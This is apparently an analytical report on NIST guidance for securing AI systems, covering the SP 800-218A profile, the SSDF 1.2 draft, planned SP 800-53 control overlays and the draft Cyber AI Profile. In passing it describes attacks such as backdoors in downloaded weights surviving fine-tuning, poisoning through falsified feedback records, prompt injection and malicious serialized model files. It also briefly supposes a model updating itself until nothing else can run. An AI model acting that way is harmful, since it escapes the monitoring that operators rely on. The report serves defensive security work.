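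The advice to retest makes sense because retraining can change many of a model's weights at once, so a model that passed a test before retraining may fail it afterwards. In ordinary software, a developer who changes one part can often show that the others are unaffected. NIST does not set a pass mark or a minimum number of tests, so two companies could both follow PW.8.2 with very different amounts of effort.

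### Rolling back or withdrawing a model

Developers can't always repair a faulty model quickly. Under RV.2.2, also high priority, NIST tells organisations to consider the time and money that rebuilding a model may take. They should decide in advance when to stop using it and when to return to an earlier version. NIST also suggests being ready to stop using the model at any time and to continue the work by other means until the risks are under control.

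This advice is among the most useful in the profile because an organisation can follow it without understanding the flaw. For example, a bank that suspects a problem in its chatbot can switch it off and send customers to human staff, provided it still employs them.

Returning to an earlier version also requires a stored copy of that version, its configuration and the other components it needs. Secure archiving of each release is a separate task, PS.3.1, which NIST rates low. An organisation that follows the ratings closely could therefore have a good rollback plan but no archived version to restore. In a note to RV.3.1, NIST also points out that reviewing the training data afterwards can help identify what went wrong, which is possible only if the data has been kept.

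### An example: fine-tuning a downloaded model

Suppose a small software firm downloads an open model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. The firm fine-tunes it on old support emails and sells the result to shops as a customer service assistant. NIST suggests considering an existing model instead of creating a new one (PW.4.1). The firm is a system producer that also does some of a model producer's work, and four tasks are especially relevant to it.

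The firm starts with PW.4.4, a high-priority task on checking third-party software. NIST recommends verifying a model's integrity, provenance and security before using it. To check integrity, the firm can compute a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash on the original developer's website. A match shows only that the firm has the file the developer released.

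Provenance is harder to verify because the firm may know who released the model but not what data went into it. If the developer has not published this information, the firm can only record that part of the model's history is unknown, as NIST recommends for training data of unknown origin. PW.4.4 also covers anything else the firm downloads, such as extra training data or an adaptation layer (a small set of additional weights that adjusts the model to a task).

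PW.6.1 covers the choice of build tools. For AI, NIST adds guidance on model serialization, which means saving a model as a file that can be loaded later. Some file formats can contain program instructions as well as numbers, and the instructions may run as soon as someone opens the file. The firm should therefore choose a safe format if the developer offers one, and scan the file before loading it. Otherwise, the firm could infect its own computers while testing the model. It can also open the file in an isolated environment, as NIST suggests under PO.5.1, and save its own version in a safe format for its customers.

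NIST rates PW.6.1 as low priority and lists safe serialization under it only as a consideration. This treatment is hard to justify for a firm that downloads models from strangers. The rating probably applies to the whole task, which in the SSDF is about compilers and similar tools, and NIST probably put serialization there because it had no better place. NIST does recommend scanning acquired models for malicious content under PW.4.4, which is high priority. But a scan can miss malicious code, so a format that cannot hold code gives stronger protection. A firm that downloads such models would do well to treat PW.6.1 as high priority.

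The firm then fine-tunes the model and tests it under PW.8.2. Any test results the original developer published apply to the original weights, which the firm has now changed. The firm should test the model both before and after fine-tuning to tell whether a problem came from the downloaded model or from its own emails. For example, it might try to make the assistant reveal a customer's address from one of those emails. If the firm later adds another year of emails, it should run the tests again.

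Under PS.2.1, a medium-priority task, the firm then publishes hashes or digital signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, and signs later changes. The shops, or whoever manages their software, can then run the same integrity check that the firm ran at the start. A digital signature also lets them check who released the file.

The firm has now completed the four tasks, and its product is safer as a result. But if the original developer's training data contained a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase, the backdoor may well have survived. The hashes matched because nobody altered the file after its release. The malware scan found nothing because the backdoor is not a program, and the tests did not include the phrase. The shops can use the firm's signature to verify that they have an exact copy of the firm's model, but that copy would still contain the backdoor.

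Suppose the original developer discovers the backdoor a year later and announces it. The firm's earlier versions all come from the same download, so reverting to one would not help. The firm would have to fine-tune a different model and test it from scratch, and the shops would have to answer their own emails in the meantime. NIST has this situation in mind when it recommends planning for the cost of a rebuild, and the firm has good reason to choose a second model in advance.

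### "What" without "how"

The firm in the example knows what to do at each step but has to work out how. In the SSDF, each task comes with implementation examples, short suggestions for carrying it out. The profile has none for AI. NIST is considering adding them in a future version and has invited readers to propose some. For now, the profile refers readers to the SSDF's examples, which are about software in general.

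Some of the general software examples carry over easily to AI models. For the task on communicating requirements to suppliers, for instance, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring suppliers to provide provenance data and a way to check integrity for every component. A buyer can demand the same for a model. Adapting a general software example to a search for backdoors in weights is much harder.

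The references attached to the tasks give some help. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes ways to reduce the damage from each type, and NIST cites it under PW.4.4 but not under PW.7.2. NIST (2025) has also begun SP 1800-44, a practical guide to how developers can carry out the SSDF's practices. The preliminary first volume, open for comment until 12 September 2025, gave only a high-level overview; detailed guidelines were to follow.

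NIST responds to complaints about the profile's gaps by saying that it is a starting point, not a checklist. NIST expects organisations to adapt or omit items and to replace its priorities with their own. This answers the complaint about serialization well, since any firm can make PW.6.1 its top priority.

Flexibility is a weaker answer to the complaint about backdoors, because it lets an organisation decide that a measure is too expensive or does not apply but does not help it find a method that it lacks. An honest organisation would report the gap, and NIST tells organisations to document the parts of a model that their secure practices do not cover. That record may be the most valuable document for a buyer to request. A buyer learns little from a supplier's statement that it follows SP 800-218A, because two suppliers can both make that statement after omitting different tasks.

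### The revision of the SSDF

NIST wrote the profile for version 1.1 of the SSDF, which dates from February 2022. On 17 December 2025, NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in response to Executive Order 14306, which President Trump signed in June 2025. The order calls for updated guidance on developing and delivering software securely and reliably. NIST took comments on the draft until the end of January 2026.

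The draft adds two practices, PO.6 and PS.4. NIST explains in a set of slides that PO.6, with three tasks, is about continuously improving security processes. PS.4, with four tasks, is about robust and reliable updates, preferably with customers controlling when they receive them. According to the change log by Booth and colleagues, the draft also rewords two tasks in the RV group and adds or revises examples for several others, including PW.4.4, PW.5.1 and PW.8.2. The log lists no changes specific to AI, and the draft's references do not include SP 800-218A.

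PS.4 would matter a good deal for AI because a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight, and customers may notice only that the answers have changed. A customer who has tested one version would want to know about the next one before relying on it. But the profile has no priority, recommendation or note for PS.4 or PO.6, because neither practice existed when NIST wrote the profile.

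NIST planned to finish version 1.2 of the SSDF by 31 March 2026. On 13 April, its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still named version 1.1 as final and listed no revision of the July 2024 AI profile. NIST also wrote there that it knew of no SSDF profiles by other organisations.

The two documents also use the number PW.3 for different things. In its 2021 draft of version 1.1, NIST moved the contents of practice PW.3 elsewhere and retired the number. It later reused the number in the AI profile for the integrity of training data. In the draft of version 1.2, the task on communicating requirements to suppliers still has the label "Formerly PW.3.1", while in the AI profile PW.3.1 is the task of checking data for poisoning. A buyer who cites "PW.3.1" in a contract should also name the document.

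## Control overlays: fitting SP 800-53 to AI systems

NIST is writing the control overlays partly to cover AI systems in use, which SP 800-218A largely leaves out. The idea came from participants at its workshops on the Cyber AI Profile. According to MeriTalk, Katerina Megas of NIST said in August 2025 that they saw a role for the Cybersecurity Framework but also wanted implementation guidance that covered security controls. NIST has since published a concept paper, an outline of one overlay and two sets of slides.

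### The concept paper and its five use cases

NIST (2025) released the concept paper and a proposed action plan on 14 August 2025. The paper proposed overlays for five "use cases", or common ways of using or building AI. NIST describes them on its use-case page, and DHInsights' *NIST retrofits cybersecurity playbook for AI age* (2025), a news article, adds examples from the paper.

| Use case | What it covers | Planned volume |
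|---|---|---|
| Predictive AI | Recommendations, classification and automated decisions, such as reviewing CVs or assessing loans | IR 8605A |
| Generative AI | Large language models that staff use to summarise or analyse information | IR 8605B |
| AI developers | SP 800-53 controls matched to the practices in SP 800-218A | IR 8605C |
| Single agent | An assistant that acts with limited supervision, such as a coding assistant | IR 8605D |
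| Multiple agents | Several agents that coordinate on a complex task | IR 8605D |

Pillitteri and Vassilev give the most detail on generative AI. In their use case, the language model runs on the organisation's servers or a supplier's and uses retrieval-augmented generation. Software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The documents may come from the organisation's files, the web or both. The choice of source affects security a good deal, because anyone can publish a web page whose text could reach the model. The use case covers internal users only, so a shop's customer service assistant would fall outside it.

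For developers, NIST plans to match SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and in its draft guidelines on the misuse of AI models (AI 800-1). This could help with the main weakness of SP 800-218A, which gives developers tasks without methods. A task matched to a control would at least come with a longer explanation and an existing assessment guide. But NIST describes this mapping as "resources pending".

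NIST limited the project's scope from the start. According to the concept paper, as quoted by DHInsights, the overlays will not be "a comprehensive set of controls for securing an enterprise". NIST assumes that an organisation already manages its user accounts and responds to incidents. Organisations can combine overlays. For example, a hospital that uses one program to predict readmissions and another to draft letters would need both the predictive and the generative overlay.

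### The method in the January 2026 outline

NIST posted the annotated outline on 8 January 2026 for discussion at a workshop six days later. The 12-page outline sketches two volumes, IR 8605 on the method and IR 8605A on predictive AI. Several sections contain only a sentence about what NIST will write there. The useful parts are the method, two example workflows and 11 worked controls.

Predictive AI is probably the easiest of the five use cases to cover with SP 800-53. A conventional predictive model takes in data and returns a score or category. It does not follow instructions in plain English, so prompt injection, the hardest problem for existing controls, mostly does not arise. Good results here would therefore be only weak evidence that the catalogue will work for chatbots and agents.

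NIST builds the overlay in three steps:

1. It takes the attacks in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2e2025, and matches them to SP 800-53 controls that could prevent them or limit the damage.
2. It identifies which of those controls are in the moderate baseline and assumes that the organisation has them in place.
3. It tailors controls for the use case.

Although the overlay assumes the baseline controls are in place, NIST can still include one of them if it has advice on applying that control to AI. For example, the organisation already has access rules, but it may never have thought about which programs can write to a model file.

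The organisation then compares the overlay with the controls it already uses. Pillitteri and Vassilev point out that organisations do not apply every control to every component. A company may scan all its office computers for known flaws but forget the server where a data scientist trains models. Its records would still list scanning as a control in use, and an overlay that assumes scanning is in place would not reveal the omission. The slides for the January workshop, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), make this comparison the last stage of the method but mark it "TBD" for predictive AI.

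### Two workflows: machine repairs and job applications

NIST originally had four predictive use cases, which separated models on the organisation's premises from models hosted by a supplier. In the outline, NIST merges them into two workflows, each covering both kinds of hosting.

In predictive maintenance, the model analyses the organisation's sensor readings from equipment, predicts which parts will fail and issues work orders for repairs. After the repairs, the organisation updates the model with what actually needed fixing.

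In candidate recruitment, the model scans CVs, predicts which applicants will succeed and does the initial screening. Members of the public supply the input. The organisation updates the model based on the outcomes of interviews and hires.

The main difference for security is who can feed the model data. SI-10(05), one of the enhancements NIST proposes for the overlay, restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A factory can do both by accepting readings only from its own sensors and only in the expected format. An employer can require a file format, but it can't limit applications to people it already trusts, because it advertises jobs to reach people it doesn't know.

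Both workflows also feed results back into the model, which gives an attacker a slower way to attack. Someone without access to the maintenance model could falsify repair records and gradually train it to classify a failing pump as healthy.

The third step of the method, tailoring for the use case, should reflect these differences, but so far it does not. None of the 11 worked controls mentions sensors, repairs, CVs or applicants, or gives different advice for the two workflows. Most of the text would apply equally well to a program that predicts house prices. At the workshop, NIST asked what value the use cases added and what role real-world examples should play in an overlay, given that its guidance usually avoids prescriptive examples. SI-10(05) suggests one answer, which is to include an example where it changes what a control can achieve.

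### What an entry contains

Each entry in the overlay has the same parts, under headings that NIST offered for comment:

- the control's number and name;
- whether the control is in the moderate baseline;
- the phases in which it applies: model training, deployment, maintenance, or "continuous" for all of them;
- assumptions, such as an existing company-wide process that the control can use;
- the tailoring;
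- the codes of the relevant attacks in AI 100-2e2025.

Besides the usual kinds of tailoring, an entry may list additional related controls and references. A summary table at the front has columns for requirement, parameter and discussion, so readers can see whether NIST has changed what a control requires or only added advice.

The attack codes are less convenient because an entry gives a code such as NISTAML.022 without naming the attack, so readers have to look it up in the taxonomy. The codes also look unfinished. For SI-04(02), on automated monitoring, NIST mentions poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information about the model, but gives only one code.

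### AC-06, least privilege

AC-06 requires organisations to give users, and programs that act for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. It is in the moderate baseline, and NIST lists it as continuous. NIST assumes access control for the AI system may be part of the organisation's general system for managing identities and permissions.

For least privilege, NIST leaves the control statement unchanged and adds a paragraph to the discussion. The organisation identifies and authorises the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines. Least privilege applies to people and to machine identities, including services and AI agents, throughout the model's life. Organisations should consider giving training pipelines, inference services (the programs that run the finished model) and monitoring tools dedicated identities. Each service account should have access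 only to specific data sets, model files and computing resources. NIST expects the necessary permissions to change over time.

In the maintenance workflow, the training pipeline might read past sensor data and save new versions of the model. The inference service might read current sensor data, load the approved model and create work orders, with no permission to change the model. The monitoring tool might have read-only access. An attacker who took over the inference service could order pointless repairs, but could not retrain the model to ignore real faults unless all three programs shared one account.

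This is sound advice, most of which a good security engineer would give about any set of programs. An assessor could already object to the shared account under the original statement, since the inference service would have more access than it needs. NIST's addition makes the objection easier to raise, because the organisation can no longer say it did not think of a training pipeline as a user.

Least privilege protects much less against the falsified repair records. The pipeline has to read those records, so it will train on the false ones using exactly the permissions it should have. The organisation can also apply least privilege by limiting who writes to the records, but a technician who enters repairs every day needs that access. The organisation needs a different control to check whether the entries are true.

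### RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning

RA-05 requires an organisation to monitor and scan its systems for known weaknesses, analyse the results and fix what it finds. It too is in the moderate baseline and applies continuously. NIST assumes that the organisation can extend its existing tools and processes.

The control statement has a blank for how often to scan. RA-05 is the only one of the 11 samples for which NIST proposes a value for a blank:

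- at system deployment;
- "after significant AI model or pipeline changes";
- at intervals that the organisation defines, based on a risk assessment.

The last item leaves part of the blank for the organisation to fill. One company could choose weekly scans and another annual ones, and both would follow the overlay as long as their risk assessments supported the choice. The other two items narrow the duty. An organisation that deployed a model without a scan would clearly violate the completed control, and an assessor could establish this from the dates. RA-05 also has a blank for how quickly the organisation must fix the weaknesses it finds, but NIST doesn't suggest how to fill it.

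The term "significant" will be hard to apply, because both workflows involve regular updates to the model and NIST does not specify whether an ordinary update counts. In its entry for CM-04, on analysing the impact of changes, NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter how a predictive model behaves. An organisation that used this warning to define "significant" would have to scan after almost every change.

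A more sensible reading is that the two controls cover different problems. RA-05 is mainly about software flaws, and replacing the library that runs the training introduces new software, while retraining a model on last month's repairs does not. The organisation should therefore rescan after replacing the library and test the model's behaviour after retraining, and NIST could clarify this in one sentence.

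In the discussion, NIST adds that a predictive AI system can have a different attack surface (the ways an attacker can try to get in) from ordinary office systems. Organisations should consider how to adapt their scanning to machine learning frameworks, specialised libraries that change often, temporary computing resources, and model files. Scanners will probably work well on the libraries, but they are of little use against a model that has learned something harmful.

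### How far NIST altered the catalogue

The 11 worked controls are a small sample, but they show what NIST means by tailoring.

| Control | In moderate baseline | Phase | Main addition for predictive AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-06, least privilege | Yes | Continuous | Minimum access for services, models and pipelines as well as people |
| CM-02, baseline configuration | Yes | Training, maintenance | Record libraries, model settings and data pipelines |
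| CM-04, impact analyses | Yes | Continuous | Analyse how a change affects the model's behaviour |
| RA-05, vulnerability scanning | Yes | Continuous | When to scan, and which AI components to include |
| SI-04(02), automated monitoring | Yes | Continuous | Look for attempts to subvert the model or extract information about it |
| SA-11(02), threat modelling | No | Training, deployment | Track weaknesses in the model, data sets and tools |
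| SA-15(01), quality metrics | No | Training, deployment | Set standards for training data and algorithms |
| SA-15(08), reuse of threat information | No | Training, deployment, maintenance | Apply lessons from earlier AI systems |
| SC-05(03), detecting denial of service | No | Deployment, maintenance | Look for abnormal queries and runaway retraining |
| SC-07(10), preventing exfiltration | No | Deployment, maintenance | Stop information about the model and its data from leaking |
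| SI-03(08), detecting unauthorised commands | No | Continuous | Check submitted data for system commands |

All 11 receive new discussion text. One, RA-05, also receives a parameter value. NIST does not change the requirement of any of them.

Assessors judge an organisation against the control statement, so most of what NIST wrote here is advice. For the five controls already in the moderate baseline, adopting the overlay would add one definite duty, the scanning schedule. The other six are enhancements from outside the baseline, so adopting the overlay would add six requirements that an organisation might not have had. NIST adds much more to an organisation's duties by selecting these enhancements than by tailoring controls.

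Some of the advice still reads like a requirement. Under SA-15(01), NIST writes that it does not expect organisations to deploy models that fail their own quality metrics. This rule about when a model may go into service is arguably the most important sentence in the outline, but NIST put it in the discussion. A company that had defined the metrics and collected evidence on them could deploy a failing model and argue that it had still met the control. If NIST wants the rule to be binding, it should move it into the control statement.

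The sample gives some support to NIST's view that SP 800-53 already has suitable controls for AI. NIST found an existing control for each purpose and could explain its use in a paragraph or two. For example, SC-05(03) addresses denial of service, which people usually think of as an outside attacker flooding a system with requests. NIST points out that a model could also cause it from inside by updating itself repeatedly until nothing else can run, and monitoring for abnormal activity should detect both kinds.

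We can't tell from the sample how much NIST will eventually change, because NIST chose these controls to illustrate the level of detail. NIST proposes another 48 for the same overlay and has not tailored any of them. With the sample, that makes 59 entries, about 6% of the catalogue. They come from 11 of the 20 families, with the most from system and information integrity (16) and system and services acquisition (11). They include event logging, the provenance of components, differential privacy (a mathematical technique for limiting what results reveal about any one person) and automatic voltage controls for electrical equipment.

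Some of these controls will give NIST more reason to fill in blanks or change requirements. The blank in AU-02 (event logging), for example, is an obvious place to require a record of the model's inputs and predictions. SI-10 (input validation) may need more than a new paragraph to work for CVs from strangers.

NIST starts with attacks and looks for existing controls, but it arranges the list by control, which also limits what readers can conclude from it. An attack with no good control would not appear, and readers would have to compare the overlay with the whole taxonomy to notice. Pillitteri and Vassilev arranged their September example by attack, listing 11 possible controls beside model poisoning. (Nine of those 11 are among the 59 in the outline.) A table like that for every attack, including attacks with no controls to list, would be the best evidence of whether the catalogue has gaps,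 and NIST could produce one from the work it has already done.

At the workshop, NIST asked whether gaps in SP 800-53 should lead to changes in the overlay, the catalogue itself or companion resources. It also asked whether the list was too long or too short, and whether there was a "magic number" of controls above which an overlay would overwhelm its readers. The answer also depends on who uses the overlay. Fifty-nine entries with a paragraph of advice each are manageable for an agency that already implements 287 controls, but they are a lot for a firm that wants to screen job applications and has one person in charge of security.

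### The moderate-impact assumption

In September 2025, Pillitteri and Vassilev assumed only that an organisation had a security programme, had chosen and implemented controls, and had a process for assessing them. By January, NIST also assumed that the AI system was moderate-impact and that the organisation had implemented the whole moderate baseline.

This approach keeps the text short because NIST doesn't have to explain 287 familiar entries again and can use the space for AI. NIST can also include an enhancement without its base control, because it assumes the organisation applied the base control to the underlying IT system.

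However, a workflow does not have a fixed impact level. A failed maintenance model may only delay printing if it covers office printers, but may lead to deaths if it covers hospital ventilators. Both organisations would use the same overlay. The hospital's high-impact system would start with 370 entries, 83 more than NIST assumes, and the overlay might give no AI advice on those 83. If the printer system is low-impact, it would start with 149, and the overlay might include enhancements to base controls that its owner never had to implement.

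Private companies may have no baseline. NIST wants them to use the overlays too, but a company with its own controls would first have to work out which of NIST's 287 controls it lacks, which is more work than reading the overlay.

In the entries for SA-11(02), SA-15(01) and SA-15(08), NIST assumes that the methods are consistent whether the organisation develops the model itself or buys it from a vendor. But an employer that rents a screening service usually can't see how the vendor modelled threats or what quality metrics it used. The employer could ask for this information in the contract, and a large one might get it.

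NIST knows that the assumption is debatable, and asked at the workshop whether the moderate baseline adequately captures the risks of AI systems, where it might miss new ones, and what NIST could do instead. NIST also notes in the outline that an overlay may be independent of any baseline.

NIST could make a modest fix by listing in each entry the base controls that entry relies on. The printer company could then implement those few and ignore the rest of the 287, and the private firm could check them against its own controls. The hospital would still need extra advice for high-impact systems, which NIST could add as notes to particular entries. Agencies that have the baseline could still use it as a shortcut.

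### The timetable and the delay

NIST has already missed two target dates. Its FAQ page listed early fiscal year 2026 as the goal for the first public draft. The federal fiscal year begins in October, so this meant the last months of 2025. NIST instead published the January outline, with a new timetable. It planned to publish drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 June. Drafts of the other volumes were to follow through 2026 and 2027, and NIST would finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

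On 2 December 2026, five months after the revised date, NIST's project page listed no draft of either volume and no reason for the delay. The only news on the page since January was the name change in October.

NIST now looks unlikely to complete the overlays in 2027. It has five volumes to draft, put out for comment and revise, and it plans to keep refining the earlier ones as it learns from the later ones. The volume on agents is planned last. An agency that wants to secure a predictive system in the meantime can consult the 59 entries, but only 11 have worked examples, and the agency will have to tailor the others itself.

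NIST is also revising the taxonomy on which it bases the overlays. On 9 November 2026, it announced a draft successor to AI 100-2e2025 (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately, and is open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST will have to check every attack code in the predictive overlay against the new edition. The delay should help the agent overlay, because its writers will have a much fuller list of attacks to match with controls.

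## The Cybersecurity Framework profile for AI

Before choosing controls from an overlay, an organisation has to decide which risks to deal with first. NIST is writing the Cyber AI Profile to help with that decision. The profile covers all 106 subcategories, or outcomes, of CSF 2.0, with notes on what AI changes. In the preliminary draft of December 2025, Megas and colleagues also rate how soon an organisation should work on each outcome. Tables fill more than 70 of the draft's roughly 100 pages.

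NIST began work on the profile with a concept paper in February 2025 and a workshop in April. According to NIST, participants were already discussing the three subjects around which the profile is now organised. NIST held a working session on each in August and September. By December, more than 6,500 people had joined the group NIST consults on the project, according to its news release on the draft.

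### Three focus areas

NIST calls the three subjects focus areas and gives each a one-word name: Secure, Defend and Thwart.

Secure covers the AI systems that an organisation uses, together with their data and suppliers. The draft's examples range from a restaurant forecasting demand to a power grid balancing its load.

Defend covers using AI for security work, such as picking out the real threats among many alerts, and the risks of doing so. In one of the draft's examples, a detection model keeps learning from daily network activity. An attacker works out how to trigger its alerts without doing damage, and repeats this until the model learns to treat the behaviour as harmless. The model then raises no alert when the behaviour is part of a real attack.

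Thwart covers attacks in which the attacker uses AI. Megas and colleagues argue that these attacks are faster, easier to launch and more adaptable than others. Their examples are emails and faked voices tailored to one employee, malware in forms that antivirus software does not recognise, and AI agents that carry out several stages of a break-in.

### Reading the tables

The draft has one table for each of the six CSF functions. A row covers one subcategory, with a column of general notes and a column for each focus area. The Defend column can also list opportunities, meaning ways in which AI could help to achieve the outcome. Each subcategory has a priority in each focus area:

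- 1 (high): work on this first, as far as resources allow;
- 2 (moderate): work on this next;
- 3 (foundational): generally important, but less urgent.

"Foundational" is a confusing name for the last level because it suggests work that should come first. Megas and colleagues say the label does not mean low priority. They describe the ratings as subjective, based on expert judgement and observations in the field, and expect organisations to change the numbers to suit their own needs.

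These four rows show how the columns work. The last is also the example row in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides for the 28 April session.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-03: understand legal and contractual duties | 3: "The legal framework regarding AI usage is evolving" | 1: AI can summarise requirements and simplify audits | 3: "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" |
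| GV.OC-05: know which services the organisation depends on | 1: identify "business outcomes that rely on AI systems" | 2: identify which defences rely on AI | 3: standard practices |
| ID.RA-06: choose and track responses to risks | 3: standard practices | 2: define when to disable the AI's autonomy | 1: standard practices, but AI "lowers the barriers to entry" for attackers |
| PR.AA-01: manage identities and credentials | 1: "Organizations need traceability between AI systems and their actions" | 2: give AI defence agents traceable identities | 1: standard practices, but AI makes it easier to gain access to credentials |

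ID.RA-06, which covers how an organisation chooses its responses to risk, has a different priority in each focus area. Under Secure, NIST found nothing about an organisation's own AI systems that changes how it should make this choice. Under Defend, AI can help predict how an incident will develop, but someone has to decide beforehand when to stop the AI from acting on its own. Under Thwart, the outcome is urgent because AI lets more people carry out attacks, though NIST says the controls needed for it remain the same.

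A priority of 1 can therefore apply to work that every organisation should already be doing. A security manager who looked only for new tasks in the profile would miss the Thwart entry for ID.RA-06, which NIST considers among the most urgent.

The priority number can have yet another meaning under Defend. Much of the Defend entry for GV.OC-03 is about how AI could speed up compliance work. A company that is satisfied with how its lawyers handle compliance could reasonably ignore this opportunity, but it would still have to protect any personal data in the logs that its AI security tools read. In its paper for the April session, NIST acknowledges that readers may not know whether a Defend priority reflects the opportunities, the other considerations or both.

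NIST doesn't explain how to combine the three focus areas' priority numbers, although an organisation has only one process for choosing its responses to risks. The numbers differ in 21 of the 31 rows of the table for the Govern function. An organisation that always used the most urgent of the three would have 13 high-priority outcomes in that table, compared with six if it used only the Secure priorities.

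### An example: a hospital buys a scheduling tool

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that predicts which patients will miss their appointments and fills the clinics accordingly. A vendor trains the tool and runs it on its own servers. The hospital mainly needs the Secure column, where these rows are especially relevant:

| Outcome | Priority under Secure | What the hospital could do |
|---|---|---|
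| GV.OC-05, dependencies | 1 | List the clinics that rely on the tool and prepare to book patients without it |
| GV.SC-03, supply chain risk as part of general risk management | 1 | Take the data behind the tool as seriously as its software |
| GV.SC-07, supplier risks | 1 | Assess the risks from the vendor and monitor them throughout the contract |
| ID.AM-07, data inventory | 1 | Record which patient data the tool uses, where they come from and what consent covers |
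| GV.SC-05, contract terms | 2 | Write security requirements into the contract |
| GV.SC-06, checks before signing | 2 | Ask how the vendor trained and evaluated the tool, and on what data |
| GV.RR-02, responsibilities | 3 | Decide who is accountable for the tool's actions |

This is useful to a hospital that has never bought AI and might not have thought of the vendor's training data as part of its supply chain. Under GV.OC-05, Megas and colleagues also advise explaining to users how to recognise the AI's mistakes and what to do about them. At this hospital, a receptionist needs to know what to do when the tool predicts that a patient will miss an appointment and books someone else into the slot, but both patients arrive.

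The ratings are less helpful for ordering the work, because they are closer to a ranking by importance than a schedule. Under NIST's definitions, the hospital should start on the outcomes rated 2 after those rated 1. If it took this literally, it would monitor the vendor before checking whether to sign a contract with it. A sensible hospital wouldn't do that, but its managers have to notice the problem themselves.

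The low rating for responsibilities under Secure, a 3, is also hard to justify. Once the tool starts double-booking patients, someone needs the authority to switch it off, and the hospital can decide who in one meeting. In the general notes for GV.RR-02, Megas and colleagues write that a human is responsible for an AI system's actions. They rate the outcome 1 under Defend but give no reason for the lower rating under Secure.

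The profile doesn't show the hospital which controls to install. The row on supplier risks does list five SP 800-53 controls, but NIST copied them from its existing mapping between CSF 2.0 and the catalogue, so the list would be the same for a payroll system. The mapping lists 28 controls for GV.SC-03, including the first control in each of the 20 families. NIST does not specify how often to review the vendor, which logs to demand or what tests the tool should pass. The planned overlays are meant to supply these details.

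### Whether to keep the priorities

Commenters complained that the definitions of the levels and the method behind the ratings were unclear. Some wanted a new level, and one of NIST's options was to add a level for prerequisite work. This would solve the hospital's problem, since the hospital could put the checks on the vendor at that level. However, NIST prefers to remove the priorities altogether.

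Besides the differences between sectors and the speed of change, NIST gives two practical reasons against priority ratings. An organisation may use several CSF profiles at once, and their priorities could conflict. The ratings could also make it harder for a security team to get funding. If the hospital's security manager asked for money for an outcome rated 3, the finance director could cite that rating to refuse. NIST adds that priorities are optional in a Community Profile, and that two of its earlier technology profiles, on satellite networks and on positioning and timing services, have none.

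But organisations had asked for help with priorities. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Project Overview*, a set of slides, says that heads of security are already busy with daily operations and "could benefit from prioritization". Without the ratings, the hospital would have to rank the 106 outcomes and their notes itself.

NIST would keep the reasons behind the ratings, but some would make little sense without the ratings. In the Secure entry for supplier risks, for example, NIST explains only that the usual methods still apply and that the risks remain extremely important. This justifies a rating of 1, but without the rating, the entry would contain almost nothing useful.

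NIST's objections apply most strongly to a single ranking for everyone. In the same April paper, it notes that priorities can work well in profiles for one sector. A hospital profile could therefore rank these outcomes with much more confidence, and NIST could leave its general AI profile unranked. Until someone writes a hospital profile, an imperfect ranking with clear reasons would probably help a small hospital more than no ranking.

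### The decision not to define AI

Megas and colleagues leave "AI" undefined and make the profile "open to the broadest sense of the term". They argue that the term has changed meaning over time and that the field changes quickly. A definition written in 2025 might exclude the systems that organisations most need to secure a few years later. A footnote quotes the definition in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but the draft does not adopt it.

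The draft lists examples of AI, including large language models, search engines, expert systems (programs that apply rules, usually written by people) and software that optimises schedules. The hospital's old scheduling program would therefore count as AI even if a programmer wrote every rule in it by hand.

The objection is that many of the notes don't fit a program with fixed rules. In the general notes for GV.OC-05, NIST writes that AI output is unpredictable, but such a program normally gives the same answer to the same input. It also has no training data to record or poison.

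This does little harm when the hospital is choosing what to do, because its staff can see that a note on training data does not apply to a program that has none. It matters more when organisations count their AI systems or compare their counts. Under ID.AM-02, organisations keep an inventory of their software, and Megas and colleagues warn that AI inside other companies' products may be hard to spot. One hospital might list three AI systems and another 300, and both could claim a complete inventory. A regulator that used the profile as a benchmark would have to decide for itself what counts as an AI system.

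NIST could keep the broad scope and label each note with the feature that makes it relevant, such as learning from data, accepting instructions in ordinary language or acting without approval. The hospital could then ignore the notes on learning for its old program and apply them to the new one. The labels would also go out of date more slowly than a definition, because new kinds of systems will often combine features that NIST has already labelled.

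### One table for protecting AI and resisting it

The same rows of the draft cover both protecting an AI system and resisting an attacker who uses AI, although these are different jobs. Megas and colleagues argue that each of the three focus areas supports the others. For example, AI defences work better when the organisation has secured them, and knowing how attackers use AI helps it protect its own systems. Barbara Cuthill, a co-author of the draft, said in NIST's news release that "ultimately every organization will have to deal with all three".

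The shared rows suit an organisation in which one team both secures AI systems and defends against attacks that use AI. The hospital's identity team, for example, would see in PR.AA-01 that it should give the scheduling tool its own account and also prepare for attackers who use AI to get at staff passwords. If the guidance were split into separate documents, the team might read only the one on securing AI systems.

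The cost is a lot of material that a given reader doesn't need. In the Govern table, 22 of the 31 Thwart entries advise only that standard practices apply, two of them with a reason. Rasmussen, the consultant who wants a shorter profile, proposed merging the four columns of notes into one and labelling each entry for AI consumers or AI developers. (His total of 428 entries assumes 107 subcategories. The draft has 106, which makes 424.)

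The proposed labels would be useful, but merging the columns would be a mistake. In ID.RA-07, which covers managing changes, NIST recommends version control for training data and model settings. The vendor can do this but the hospital can't, and a label would show the hospital that it should ask the vendor. Merged columns would no longer show that the same outcome can be urgent for one purpose and routine for another.

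Megas and colleagues asked reviewers whether the three areas should appear side by side or separately. The choice would matter less in a spreadsheet, since the hospital could hide the columns it does not need and show them again later. If NIST keeps the numeric priorities, it would still need a rule for combining the three given for one outcome.

### What participants asked for in 2026

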